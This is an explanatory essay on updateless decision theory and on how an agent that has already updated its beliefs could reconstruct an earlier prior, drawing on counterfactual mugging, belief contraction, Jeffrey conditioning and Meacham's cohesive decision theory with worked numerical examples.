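# Reconstructing an Earlier Prior to Act On After Learning

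## Choosing by a prior one no longer holds

On the usual view in decision theory, an agent that is unsure what the world is like should learn what it can, revise its probabilities, and take the act that looks best by the revised ones. Updateless choice is a rival view, worked out since 2009 mostly in online discussion. An updateless agent uses the probabilities it had before it learned its situation. It finds the complete plan that looked best by those probabilities and does what that plan prescribes for the situation it is now in. Sometimes this means giving something up and getting nothing back.

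Acting on an earlier prior is straightforward for an agent that was updateless from the start, because it still has its plan. An agent that becomes updateless later has already replaced its old probabilities with new ones. It must somehow reconstruct the probabilities it now wants to act on, which it may never have had. This problem belongs partly to decision theory and partly to epistemology, the study of knowledge and reasonable belief.

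### Prior, posterior and policy

A credence is a degree of belief, written as a probability between 0 and 1. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009), the post that first described updateless choice, uses the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. Red then red has probability 5/10 × 4/9, or 4/18, and so does white then white. Red then white has probability 5/18, and so does white then red. These four credences are the agent's prior, the probabilities it holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account.

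Now the first ball comes out red. Bayesians learn by a rule called conditioning. The agent first drops the possibilities that the evidence excludes, here the two that begin with white, and then rescales the rest so that they sum to 1. The remaining two had probabilities of 4/18 and 5/18, which sum to a half, so each of them doubles. The agent now has a credence of 4/9 that the second ball is red and 5/9 that it is white. That is its posterior, the probabilities that result from taking the evidence into account. "Prior" and "posterior" are relative to the evidence, so the same numbers will serve as the prior when somebody draws a third ball.

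Before the first draw, the agent's credence that the second ball would be red was 1/2. This is the average of its two possible posteriors, 4/9 after red and 5/9 after white, weighted by the probability of each draw. *Superconditioning* (2024), a paper on when a shift from prior to posterior can count as conditioning, discusses the general principle, which philosophers call reflection. An agent that has kept only its posterior has just one term of this average, which isn't enough to determine the rest.

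A policy is a plan for what to do after each thing the agent might observe. Suppose the agent wins a unit for guessing the colour of the second ball and has four policies to choose from. "Name the colour the first ball did not have" wins with prior probability 5/9, "always say red" and "always say white" each win with probability 1/2, and "repeat the first colour" wins with probability 4/9. An agent that ranks policies by the prior picks the first policy, so it says white after seeing red, as does an agent that looks only at its posterior.

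The two agree here because of how a policy's expected value is calculated. It is the sum, over all possible observations, of the probability of each observation times the expected payoff of the planned response. If the payoff after red depends only on what the agent does after red, and likewise for the other observations, the agent maximizes the sum by maximizing each term separately. The probability of an observation only scales its own term, so updating makes no difference to the choice. Dai used the urn to show that a decision procedure with no explicit updating step still arrives at the predictions a Bayesian would make.

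### Counterfactual mugging

The agreement fails when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. The standard case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts choices accurately and never lies, tells the agent that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks for $100. It says that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay on tails. The coin will not be tossed again, and Omega will not return.

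By the posterior this is simple. Heads has probability 0 and paying loses $100. By the prior, the policy of refusing is worth nothing on either side of the coin, and the policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

So an updateless agent pays.

It is worth seeing how little this depends on the coin being fair. Write h for the prior chance of heads. Paying is then worth 10,000h − 100(1 − h), or 10,100h − 100, which is positive whenever h is above 1/101. With a coin so biased that it lands heads once in a hundred tosses, the policy of paying still comes out a dollar ahead. Omega need not be a perfect predictor either. With a fair coin, it is enough that being the paying sort raises the chance of a favourable prediction by more than one percentage point. (All this assumes that each dollar matters as much as the last, as Dai also assumed when working through the case.)

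The two best-known decision theories both refuse. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about; evidential decision theory ranks them by how good the news would be that one had done them. Once the coin is down, neither finds anything to be said for paying. Yet both can see the value of agreeing to pay if someone asks early enough, as the LessWrong reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) points out. For an evidential agent, early enough means any time before it sees the coin. A causal agent has less time: it will commit only before Omega has examined it, because afterwards it regards the prediction as something its decision can no longer affect. (Both results suppose that the agent gives no credence to being a simulation inside Omega's prediction.)

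*Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, as estimated by its prior beliefs. Ranking whole policies avoids a possible failure in Dai's first version of the theory, which ranked acts one at a time. For example, someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that ranks single acts may take the $10 if its prior leads it to expect that it would choose $10 on the other result. An agent that compares policies takes the $20 whichever way the coin lands. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses ranking policies under the name "policy selection", as part of a search for decision procedures suitable for advanced AI.

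### Adopting the view early or late

The agent learned about Omega's game only after the coin had landed, so it had no chance to sign a contract, make a promise or adopt a rule with this game in mind. Nesov designed the case this way to rule out explicit precommitment.

An agent facing Omega may have fixed its policy before the coin fell, perhaps through a general resolution to follow whatever plan looks best in advance. When Omega asks, this agent carries out its plan. It doesn't need to remember any probabilities, because it needed them only to choose the plan. Philosophers who write about choice over time have a related notion called resolute choice, which Martín Soto (2024), in a comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, describes as being able to commit to a policy.

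The other agent has always acted on its posteriors. It becomes convinced that updateless choice is right only after hearing that the coin landed tails. This makes it a late adopter, an agent that starts choosing updatelessly only after it has learned facts that matter to the choice. It has no plan to carry out, so it would have to work one out now from a prior it has already replaced by conditioning.

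How a late adopter acts depends a good deal on what "becoming updateless" means. Julian Stastny (2023), in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, considers an agent that starts with some ordinary decision theory and rewrites itself to keep the commitments that theory recommends. Which commitments it acquires depends on what it would have endorsed when it rewrote itself. Arbital's *Son of CDT* describes the same dependence in a successor whose code a causal agent has written. The successor treats the moment of its creation as special, and it treats a prediction based on its own code differently from one based on its predecessor's code.

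Dai framed the choice as one between freezing and rewinding. The original question was about an agent's selfish values, but in a comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), Dai described freezing in a way that fits here, as becoming updateless with respect to the prior one has at the time of the change. A late adopter that freezes today will pay the next Omega that brings a new coin. It will not pay the current Omega, because its frozen credences already reflect that the coin landed tails. To pay this Omega, it has to rewind, which requires an earlier prior to return to. Dai reported not knowing what conclusion to draw, and whether an agent that knows how the coin fell has any reason to rewind is disputed.

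If a late adopter does want to choose by its earlier prior, it can do so with almost no effort in Nesov's case. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) traces the two 0.5s in the calculation to Omega's statement that the coin was fair. The late adopter can therefore take the probability from the description of the problem, without having to recall what it believed before the toss.

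Discussions of updateless choice nearly always assume a prior without justifying it. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski (2024) observes that writers generally set the agent's prior equal to the probabilities in the problem description, and then asks, "How did the agent get the correct prior?" The description of counterfactual mugging doesn't even contain the right prior, because in it the coin has already landed tails. The reader silently replaces that information with 50–50 odds. Demski considers this step from a described situation to a sensible prior extremely important and thinks it needs study in its own right.

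Even in the coin example, someone has to specify which facts the agent sets aside and which it keeps. A reader of Nesov's post invented a second being, No-mega, who pays $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the prior chance of meeting No-mega and 1 − p the chance of meeting Omega. The policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950(1 − p), and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000p, so paying is best only while p is below about one third. An agent that has just met Omega knows that No-mega is not there, but it also knows that the coin did not land heads, and an updateless agent disregards that. The usual version keeps Omega's presence and sets aside the result of the toss. Few people object, because the result of a coin toss is easy to remove from what the agent knows.

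Most situations have no coin toss to supply the prior probability. *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a case in which Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob steals a little anyway. Retaliating now would only leave Alice worse off. On the updateless view, it may still be right for her to follow through, provided that Bob was unlikely to steal from someone who carries out such threats, because she would then rarely have to retaliate. If Alice chose her policy beforehand, she had some estimate of how unlikely that was. If she becomes updateless only after the theft, she has to estimate how probable it was that Bob would do what she now knows he did, and the case doesn't specify that probability.

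### The transfer example

An example made up for this reference shows the difficulty. An agent will turn out to be either strong or weak, for example in how much it owns at the end of a contest. It deals with a counterparty, another agent that can predict its policy and whose gains depend on that policy. If the agent turns out weak, the counterparty gives it 3 units, provided that the agent's policy is to hand over 1 unit if it turns out strong. The agent then learns that it is strong. Should it hand over the unit?

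Let s be the prior chance of being strong. The policy of keeping everything brings in nothing from the arrangement either way. The policy of giving costs 1 unit with probability s and earns 3 units with probability 1 − s, so it is worth

3(1 − s) − s = 3 − 4s.

This is positive when s is below 3/4. By a prior with s at one half, giving is worth a full unit and the agent should give. With s at 0.9, giving loses 0.6 of a unit on average and the agent should keep what it has. Setting s to 1 yields −1, which is how things look by the posterior, now that the agent knows it is strong. (The units measure value to the agent; the counterparty may value the same goods differently.)

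The transfer example has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with different stakes. If an agent can give up c in one case to gain b in the other, giving is the better policy when the prior probability of the case where it gives is below b/(b + c). With Omega's stakes this threshold is 100/101, so refusing is better only if the coin is almost certain to land tails, and a late adopter could misjudge the coin badly and still choose correctly. In the transfer example, honest estimates could easily fall on either side of the threshold. An agent that puts s at 0.7 gives, and one that puts it at 0.8 does not.

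The late adopter can't tell from its present beliefs which s to use, because learning that it was strong would have raised its credence in being strong to 1 from any starting point above zero. It could try to recall what it thought the day before, when it may already have had good reason to expect to do well, and arrive at something like 0.9. It could go back further, to before it knew anything about its own abilities. It could choose one half because it has no reason to favour strong or weak. Or it could look for the prior it ought to have had, even if it never did. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) defends something close to this last option, arguing that agents that become aware of possibilities they had never considered should act on the priors they now believe they should have set at the outset. These candidates can easily fall on opposite sides of 3/4, and nothing in the example favours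 one over another.

It also matters who chooses s. An agent that sets s before it knows the outcome has a stake in getting it right, since too low a figure may lead it to give on poor terms and too high a figure may lose it the 3 units. A late adopter already knows that it is strong, so it keeps a unit if s is above 3/4 and gives that unit to the counterparty if s is below. If the agent announces 0.8 and the counterparty insists on 0.7, each has named a number that favors it. The one fact they agree on, that the agent turned out strong, does little to settle the dispute because it is unsurprising under either figure.

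## Why present beliefs do not determine the earlier ones

In the transfer example, the agent that learned it was strong reached the same posterior whatever nonzero prior probability it had started with. Every agent that learns by conditioning loses some information about its prior in this way, and a little algebra shows exactly what it loses and keeps.

### What conditioning removes

An agent has a prior P over a finite list of possibilities. It then learns something that leaves open only the possibilities in a set E, which has prior probability α. To condition on E, the agent sets the probability of each possibility outside E to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by α. The result is the posterior Q.

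Now try to go back. Inside E, each prior probability was α times what it is now. Outside E, the prior probabilities summed to 1 − α, and Q has only zeros there, so it puts no further limit on them. Dividing them by 1 − α gives a distribution R, which is what the agent believed about the excluded possibilities on the supposition that one of them was true. The prior was therefore

P = αQ + (1 − α)R.

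Every prior that leads to Q has this form. Conversely, every prior of this form leads to Q. Pick any α above 0 and no greater than 1, pick any R over the excluded possibilities, and mix. An agent with that prior that learns E drops the R part, has αQ left, and divides by α to get Q. So the possible priors are exactly these mixtures. (If α is 1, the agent was certain of E all along. It can't be 0, because conditioning would then mean dividing by zero.)

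Conditioning on E preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities inside E, so if the agent now thinks one of them twice as likely as another, it thought so before. Gärdenfors (1991), in *Belief Revision and Relevance*, reports this as one of the arguments for conditioning. The agent has lost one number for each possibility that E excludes, namely that possibility's earlier probability.

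Even the urn with five red and five white balls shows that different priors can lead to the same present credence. After a red first ball, the agent has a credence of 4/9 that the second is red. It would have the same credence if the urn had started with nine red and ten white balls, since eight of the remaining eighteen would be red. In the ten-ball urn, the first ball had a 1/2 probability of being red, and after a white first ball the second would have been red with probability 5/9. In the nineteen-ball urn, these probabilities are 9/19 and 1/2. An agent that remembers only its credence of 4/9 cannot tell which of these priors it started with.

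The value of a policy splits along the same line. Let u be the policy's expected payoff if E is true, calculated with Q, and let v be its expected payoff if E is false, calculated with R. By the prior, the policy is worth

αu + (1 − α)v.

Present beliefs determine only u. This is easy to miss because in most decisions, such as the guess about the second ball, the second term is the same for every option, so the agent can choose correctly without knowing α or R.

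In the transfer example, E is the event that the agent is strong, so α is s, u is −1 and v is 3, and only the second term is positive. Giving was therefore worth +1 with s at 0.5 and −0.6 with s at 0.9. The posterior is the same in both cases, so two agents with identical present beliefs can have earlier priors under which opposite policies are best.

R has no effect here only because there is one way to be weak. Suppose there are two, and the counterparty can get its 3 units to the agent in only one of them. Let r be the weight that R gives to this reachable kind of weakness. Giving is now worth 3r(1 − s) − s. For an agent that still had its old s of 0.5, this would be 1.5r − 0.5, which is +1 if r is 1 and −0.2 if r is 0.2, so the agent could not decide whether to give from s alone.

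An agent with no information about α or R can be sure of a policy only if that policy does at least as well as every alternative, both as judged by Q and in each excluded possibility. Neither giving nor keeping passes this test.

### When the calculation can be run backwards

Some learning is reversible. In *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, Liang (2022) derives the odds form of Bayes' rule by applying the usual formula to two hypotheses and dividing one result by the other. The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Anyone who still has the likelihood ratio can therefore recover the prior odds by dividing the posterior odds by it.

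Liang gives the example of a medical condition that 1 person in 100 has. A test comes out positive for 95% of people with the condition and 5% of people without it, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 19. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and a positive result raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. A patient who remembers the 16% and the likelihood ratio can convert the 16% to odds and divide by 19 to recover the prior odds.

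A patient who kept both likelihoods can also recover α. The prior chance of a positive result was 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05, or 5.9%. The likelihood ratio alone is not enough to calculate this figure. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) compares two text messages asking for money. One comes from a relative, who would send it with probability 2/3 if in need and 1/3 if not. The other comes from an acquaintance, who would send it with probabilities 0.0002 and 0.0001. The ratio is 2 in both cases, so a reader who fully trusts these figures ends up with the same posterior about the sender's need. But if the prior probability of need was 1/2, the prior chance of receiving the message was 1/2 for the relative and 0.00015 for the acquaintance. A policy that also covers what to do when no message arrives may depend heavily on that difference.

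Dividing the posterior odds by the likelihood ratio recovers the old prior only if the agent updated correctly. People often mistake the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds, an error known as base-rate neglect. A patient who makes this error after the positive test, which has a likelihood ratio of 19, ends up with odds of 19 to 1. Dividing by 19 then gives even odds, which the patient never held as a prior.

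The bigger limitation is that undoing the update works only if the evidence excluded neither hypothesis. Suppose the agent in the transfer example has kept all its likelihoods. The probability of finding itself strong was 1 if it was strong and 0 if it was weak. To undo the update, it would have to divide by 0. Any prior chance of weakness multiplied by 0 gives the 0 it has now, so even complete likelihoods do not narrow down s.

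Counterfactual mugging seems easier because a hypothesis about the coin can survive the toss, but the agent still cannot recover the prior weight of a hypothesis that the toss eliminated. Suppose the agent has heard that the coin landed tails, and now thinks it was fair with probability 1/3 and had tails on both sides with probability 2/3. Tails had probability 1/2 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. Dividing each posterior probability by its likelihood gives 2/3 and 2/3, so the two hypotheses started out equal and the prior probability of tails was 3/4. (Moving from "the coin was fair" to a credence of 1/2 takes a further norm, David Lewis's Principal Principle, which Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, describes as tying beliefs about a proposition to beliefs about its chance.) But the agent may once have given some credence t to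 a coin with two heads, a hypothesis that seeing tails eliminated. In that case the prior probability of tails was 3/4 × (1 − t), but the calculation gives 3/4 whatever t was.

An agent that is certain of E cannot get the likelihoods from its own posterior. Its likelihood for E under a hypothesis h is its credence in E and h together, divided by its credence in h. Because it is certain of E, those two credences are equal, so the likelihood is 1 for every hypothesis it has not ruled out. The patient is sure that the test was positive, and is just as sure of it on the supposition of being healthy. The likelihood ratio is then 1 to 1, and dividing the posterior odds by it leaves them unchanged. The patient may know that the test gives false positives 5% of the time, but that is a fact about the test, not the patient's present conditional credence about this result. Philosophers of science call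 the loss of informative likelihoods once evidence is certain the problem of old evidence. Gärdenfors notes a related oddity in the standard definition of relevance, which counts one claim as relevant to another if learning it would change the other's probability. Under that definition, any claim that already has probability 1 is irrelevant to everything.

### Evidence short of certainty

An agent that never becomes certain of its evidence keeps more information about its earlier beliefs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for evidence that changes credences without making anything certain, as when someone sees a piece of furniture in a dimly lit room and can't be sure of its colour (an example from *Superconditioning*). The agent divides the possibilities into groups, such as by colour, and gives each group a new probability while keeping the ratios between probabilities within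 each group the same. The new probability of a claim A is then the sum, over the groups, of the old probability of A given that group times the group's new probability. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, state the condition for using the rule: the probability of A given each group must be the same before and after the shift.

Suppose the agent in the transfer example receives an unclear report that leaves it 99% sure of being strong. Its credences about the ways of being weak have shrunk in proportion, so the ratios among them haven't changed, and it can work out R from its present beliefs. But it can't work out α from them, because odds of 99 to 1 could have come from odds of 9 to 1 (s = 0.9) through a report that multiplied them by 11, or from even odds (s = 0.5) through a report that multiplied them by 99. If the agent recorded the factor, it can divide its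 present odds by that factor and recover its whole prior. Otherwise, it faces the original question about whether to give.

With more than two groups, it needs one factor per group, but only the factors' relative sizes matter because the prior must sum to 1. If no factor is 0, storing the factors takes much less space than storing a full prior.

Rudolf Carnap held that no empirical claim really gets a probability of 1 and that calling one accepted is only an approximation, so nothing is ever fully ruled out. *Giving Up Certainties* objects that this proposal creates a difficult computational problem, on top of the problem of assigning priors to all the sentences of a reasonably rich language. The proposal would also solve only part of a late adopter's problem, at best. Tiny leftover credences would preserve R if every shift had followed Jeffrey's rule on the same grouping, but α would still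 depend on a factor that those credences don't contain.

### When the evidence itself is unknown

So far the agent has known what it learned. But people often can't say what changed their minds, and an agent may have no way to express its evidence. Diaconis and Zabell worked out when one distribution could have come from another by conditioning in a richer space, with extra propositions that the agent need not have beliefs about. As *Superconditioning* restates the theorem, there must be a number B such that no possibility's posterior probability is more than B times its prior probability. With finitely many possibilities, this requires only that whatever has a positive probability now also had one before.

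Present beliefs do not determine the earlier ones because one can always invent a signal that would have led from a proposed prior to the present beliefs. Suppose an agent now has a credence of 4/9 in red and 5/9 in white, and someone suggests that it started at 99% red. The agent could have seen a signal that always appears if the ball is white and appears about 8 times in 1,000 if it is red. Under that prior, the probability that the ball is white and the signal appears is 0.01, and the probability that the ball is red and the signal appears is 0.008. These are in the ratio 5 to 4, so conditioning on the signal gives exactly the present credences. A signal can be constructed in the same way for a prior of 1% red or 60% red.

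With the mixtures, the agent at least kept the ratios among the surviving possibilities. An agent that doesn't know what it learned is worse off, because it can't rely on those ratios either. It can reject a prior only if that prior ruled out something the agent now thinks possible.

An agent that can list every posterior it might have ended up with can sometimes narrow down its prior a great deal. *Superconditioning* extends the theorem to this case, showing that conditioning can account for the whole set if and only if the prior satisfies reflection, meaning it is a weighted average of the set's members. In the urn example, the prior credence in a red second ball must then be between 4/9 and 5/9, which is close to the true value of 1/2 even if the agent doesn't know the weights. In the transfer example, the possible credences in being strong were 1 and 0, which rules out no value of s.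 The list constrains the prior tightly when the evidence could only have moved beliefs a little, and not at all when the evidence was certain to settle the question.

Economists have a similar result from the study of laboratory data. According to Noor and Yang's summary, Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv gave a geometric condition under which Bayes' rule can account for someone's beliefs. With a finite set of posteriors, it is enough that the prior is a weighted average of them in which each one has some positive weight. In the transfer example, any s strictly between 0 and 1 meets this condition.

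Liang's construction shows why nothing more is needed. It assigns a weight to each posterior and takes their weighted average as the prior. The likelihood of a signal in a given state is then the probability its posterior gives to that state, times the weight of that posterior, divided by the state's prior probability. If the posterior of 4/9 for red has a weight of 0.9 and the posterior of 5/9 has a weight of 0.1, the prior is about 0.456. The signal that leads to 4/9 must then appear with a probability of about 88% if the second ball is red and 92% if it is white. These are valid likelihoods, so we can't tell from the two posteriors that the prior was 0.5 rather than 0.456.

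Knowing how the evidence came about would narrow down the possible earlier beliefs. Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, show that if experimenters place no limits on how subjects understand the experiment, any behaviour fits standard updating, including apparent overconfidence and beliefs that seem to move too little. Bayes' rule becomes testable when experimenters restrict what subjects can suppose, for instance by generating the information in front of them.

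If the agent understood its evidence correctly, a record of how often each posterior came up is enough to recover the prior, since it supplies the weights for averaging the posteriors. But Noor and Yang also report a 2025 result by Pooya Molavi for agents that may have misunderstood where their evidence came from. For these agents, the average posterior need only give probability 0 to whatever the prior gave probability 0, so the prior is almost as unconstrained as it is when only one posterior is known.

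### Contraction, the theory of giving up a belief

To get from Q back to a prior, an agent has to stop being certain of something. Belief revision theory calls this contraction. It differs from expansion, which adds a belief, and from revision, which adds a belief that contradicts what the agent already accepts. Fermé (1999), in *Revising the AGM Postulates*, credits the first steps to Isaac Levi and to Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson.

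Olsson, in *Can Information Theory Help Us Remove Outdated Beliefs?* (1995), illustrates contraction with a newspaper reader. The morning paper reports that Herman has confessed to a crime, and the reader becomes certain that Herman did it. The next day the confession turns out to have been a rumour, so the reader has to give up that certainty without becoming certain of the opposite. A late adopter, by contrast, has no doubt that it is strong and would set that fact aside only to rank its policies. Contraction can serve that purpose too. Gärdenfors uses it hypothetically to repair the definition of relevance. He removes a known fact and then asks what difference learning it would make.

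Gärdenfors describes contraction as "backwards" conditioning. Its most important postulate, recovery, requires that an agent that gives up a belief and then learns it again by conditioning end up where it began. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* lists recovery among the most debated topics in the field, and some models of belief do without it. But a late adopter that wants the prior behind its actual posterior Q has to accept recovery, because a prior that didn't lead to Q when conditioned on E could not be the one it lost.

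With recovery required, every contraction is again a mixture of the present distribution and one in which the abandoned belief is false, by a theorem that Olsson takes from Gärdenfors. The postulates require only that the present distribution's share, α, be less than 1. In Olsson's example, an agent gives five possibilities probabilities of 1/4, 3/4, 0, 0 and 0. The agent then gives up its certainty that one of the first three is true. The table shows three results that satisfy recovery. The last column adds a policy, like the one in the transfer example, that loses 1 unit if either of the first two possibilities is true and gains 3 if the fifth is true.

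| Contracted distribution | α | R over the fourth and fifth possibilities | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8, 3/8, 0, 0, 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 | +1 |
| 1/8, 3/8, 0, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1 and 0 | −0.5 |
| 1/16, 3/16, 0, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 and 1/3 | +0.5 |

The first two rows have the same α but opposite recommendations. The third has a lower α than the first and less of R on the possibility that pays, so the two changes have opposing effects.

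Gärdenfors has a further postulate about R, but it only requires consistency. If the agent gives up "A and B" and thereby comes to think that A may be false, the relative probabilities of the ways A could be false must be the same as if it had given up A alone. The postulate doesn't determine what those probabilities are. Gärdenfors holds that rationality constraints can't select a single contraction and that pragmatic factors have to be added. He proposes an ordering of beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", in which the agent gives up its least entrenched beliefs first. The agent can't get this ordering from Q, because Q assigns probability 1 to all of these beliefs.

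The agent can't get R by conditioning its present beliefs on E being false, because they now give that probability 0. Gärdenfors defines revision as first contracting to make room for the new belief and then conditioning on it. Getting R from a revision of this kind would be circular, because the agent needs R to do the contraction. Even with R, the agent would still need the share α. Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Belief Contraction Using Argumentation*, call the right proportion an open issue that the literature has largely ignored.

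Some have tried to narrow the choice. Olsson objects that the postulates allow an agent to become more opinionated by giving up a belief. Suppose an agent divides its credence equally between two possibilities, then drops its certainty that one of them is true. It may now put 14/16 on a third. Olsson measures uncertainty by entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly and zero when one possibility has all of it. In this example entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.67, and a proposed extra axiom forbids such a fall. The axiom is reasonable, but it does not narrow the choice in the transfer example. The agent there is certain that it is strong, so its entropy is already zero, and every s between 0 and 1 raises it.

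A stronger approach is to choose the contraction with the most entropy. In *Probabilistic Belief Contraction*, Ramer, Nayak and Ramachandran (2012) say the subject has been neglected because it is difficult to find a reasonable way to reverse conditioning, and they study a solution by Ramer that uses maximum entropy. In the transfer example, maximizing the entropy of the whole distribution gives s = 1/2, so the agent should give. But if the agent distinguishes four ways of being strong, which it now considers equally likely, and only one way of being weak, the distribution with the most entropy gives each of the five possibilities 1/5. Then s = 4/5, and the agent should keep its unit.

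## Which earlier credences are meant

A late adopter's present beliefs fit many priors, so it must first decide which one it is trying to recover. This could be the first credences it ever held, the ones it ought to have held, or something else. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) states a decision rule that depends on the answer and considers several possibilities.

### Cohesive decision theory

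The rule comes from a debate about agents that do badly because they can't commit in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine Satan cutting an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offering them to Eve in turn. The whole apple is worth 1 unit to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Whatever she does with the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her, because one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. So she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could have committed at the start to stopping after ten pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and avoided the penalty.

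Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's inability to bind herself and see no fault in her decision theory. Meacham replies that even an agent without this ability can avoid the loss, by choosing the acts it would have wanted to bind itself to. This is cohesive decision theory. It ranks what Meacham calls comprehensive strategies, which are policies that assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face. The value of a strategy S is

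CoEU(S) = Σᵢ ic(wᵢ : S) · iu(wᵢ).

Each wᵢ is a complete way the world could be, iu(wᵢ) is the value the agent initially placed on it, and ic(wᵢ : S) is the agent's initial credence in wᵢ, supposing that the agent follows S. Evidential decision theorists treat this supposition as ordinary conditional probability, while causal decision theorists use a measure of what following S would bring about. The agent finds the best strategy and then does what that strategy prescribes for the problem at hand. A decision problem includes the agent's current credences, so what the agent has learned affects which part of the strategy applies, but not how the strategies rank.

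The rule suits a late adopter because the agent needs no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment to follow it. It does need ic, though. Meacham also gives a version that an agent can apply using only its current credences, its current utilities and the available acts:

CoEU₂(S) = Σᵢ cr(icᵢ) Σⱼ icᵢ(wⱼ : S) · u(wⱼ).

The agent lists the credence functions it might have started with, ic₁, ic₂ and so on. It calculates the value of S under each one, using its present utilities u. Then it averages the results, weighting each by cr(icᵢ), its present credence that it started with icᵢ.

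Suppose the agent in the transfer example thinks it started with s at either 0.5 or 0.9. Giving is worth +1 by the lower figure and −0.6 by the higher one. If q is its present credence in the lower figure, giving is worth

q − 0.6(1 − q) = 1.6q − 0.6,

which is positive when q is above 0.375. An agent that finds the two figures equally likely should therefore give, for an average gain of 0.2.

A late adopter can apply the averaging formula without knowing its old prior, as long as it has beliefs about what that prior was. But it holds these beliefs now, and learning that it is strong can change them. Suppose the agent would consider the two figures equally likely if it left the outcome aside, and believes that its early forecasts were well calibrated, so that things it gave a credence of 0.9 happened nine times in ten and things it gave 0.5 happened half the time. Being strong is then evidence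 that it started at 0.9, by a ratio of 9 to 5. Its q falls from 1/2 to 5/14, or about 0.357, and now it should keep the unit. Although the agent applied the formula correctly, the fact it was trying to set aside has reversed its choice. To prevent this, it would have to use the weights it had before it learned the outcome, and it may no longer have those credences either.

### What "initial" could mean

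In a long footnote, Meacham considers three readings of ic. Taken literally, it is the first credence function the agent ever had. Meacham finds this uncomfortable, because using the first function seems as arbitrary as using the last. Meacham prefers to read ic as something like the agent's ur-priors, the credences it ought to have if it had no evidence whatsoever. Objective Bayesians hold that these are the same for everyone, and subjective Bayesians that they can differ from one agent to another. Dennis Whitcomb suggested a related reading, on which ic stands for the initial credences of an ideal subject in the agent's situation. (The footnote also extends the rule to strategies for all possible agents at once.)

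The weights in the averaging formula mean different things on these readings. If ic is the agent's actual first credence function, q is a belief about the agent's own past, and an old diary could settle it. If ic is an ur-prior, q is a belief about what one ought to think without evidence. Learning that one is strong seems to have no bearing on that, so q should stay at 1/2 and the agent should give. The outcome no longer influences the weights, but a diary wouldn't help either, and the agent would have to work out q by thinking about what rationality requires, which philosophers disagree about.

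Whitcomb's reading leaves open how much of the agent's situation the ideal subject shares. An ideal subject that had the same years of training might start with a credence of 0.9 in s, while one that knew only that there would be a contest might start at 0.5.

### Kinds of ur-prior

Ur-priors have uses in epistemology that have nothing to do with updateless choice. One of them concerns forgetting. Suppose someone learns that a fair coin landed heads and later forgets the result. Their credence in heads should presumably go back to about 0.5, but conditioning never lowers a credence of 1, so they would have to stay certain of something they can't remember. In a later paper on ur-priors, Meacham examines a rule that avoids this. At any time, an agent's credence in a claim A should be

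cr(A) = up(A | E),

where up is its ur-prior and E is all the evidence it has at that time. Once the result of the toss drops out of E, the credence returns to 0.5. A late adopter wants to make the same return for the purpose of one calculation, without forgetting anything.

Meacham distinguishes three accounts of what up is. On the first, it is the agent's initial credences. On the second, which Meacham calls the functional account, it is any function that yields the agent's credences at every time when conditioned on the agent's evidence at that time. On the third, it represents the agent's evidential standards, meaning something in the agent's present state of mind, such as what the agent finds plausible apart from its evidence or what it thinks it should believe given various bodies of evidence.

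Each account also comes in a bare form and a loaded form. In the loaded form, up has to satisfy further norms of rationality, such as the Principal Principle. If an agent's initial credences or standards violate these norms, the agent uses the rational function closest to them. The loaded functional account instead excludes irrational functions. The table shows what each account implies for a late adopter in three awkward cases.

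| Account of the ur-prior | Agent with no first moment | Irrational first credences | Changed standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial credences, bare | No ur-prior | Keeps the error; no answer if the credences were incoherent | Ignores the change |
| Initial credences, loaded | Any rational function | Closest rational function | Ignores the change |
| Functional, bare | Any function that fits the whole history | Keeps the error if one function fits the whole history; otherwise none | None, if the agent's beliefs changed with its standards |
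| Functional, loaded | Any rational function that fits the whole history | None | None, if the agent's beliefs changed with its standards |
| Evidential standards, bare | Present standards, if coherent | Present standards, if coherent | New standards, if coherent |
| Evidential standards, loaded | Closest rational function to present standards | Closest rational function to present standards | Closest rational function to new standards |

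An agent could lack a first moment because it has existed forever, or because it existed at every moment after noon but not at noon itself. Such an agent had no first credence function, so on the loaded version of the initial-credence account, all rational functions fit equally well. This is harmless if the aim is to criticise irrational beliefs, but it doesn't help an agent that needs to know whether s is above 3/4.

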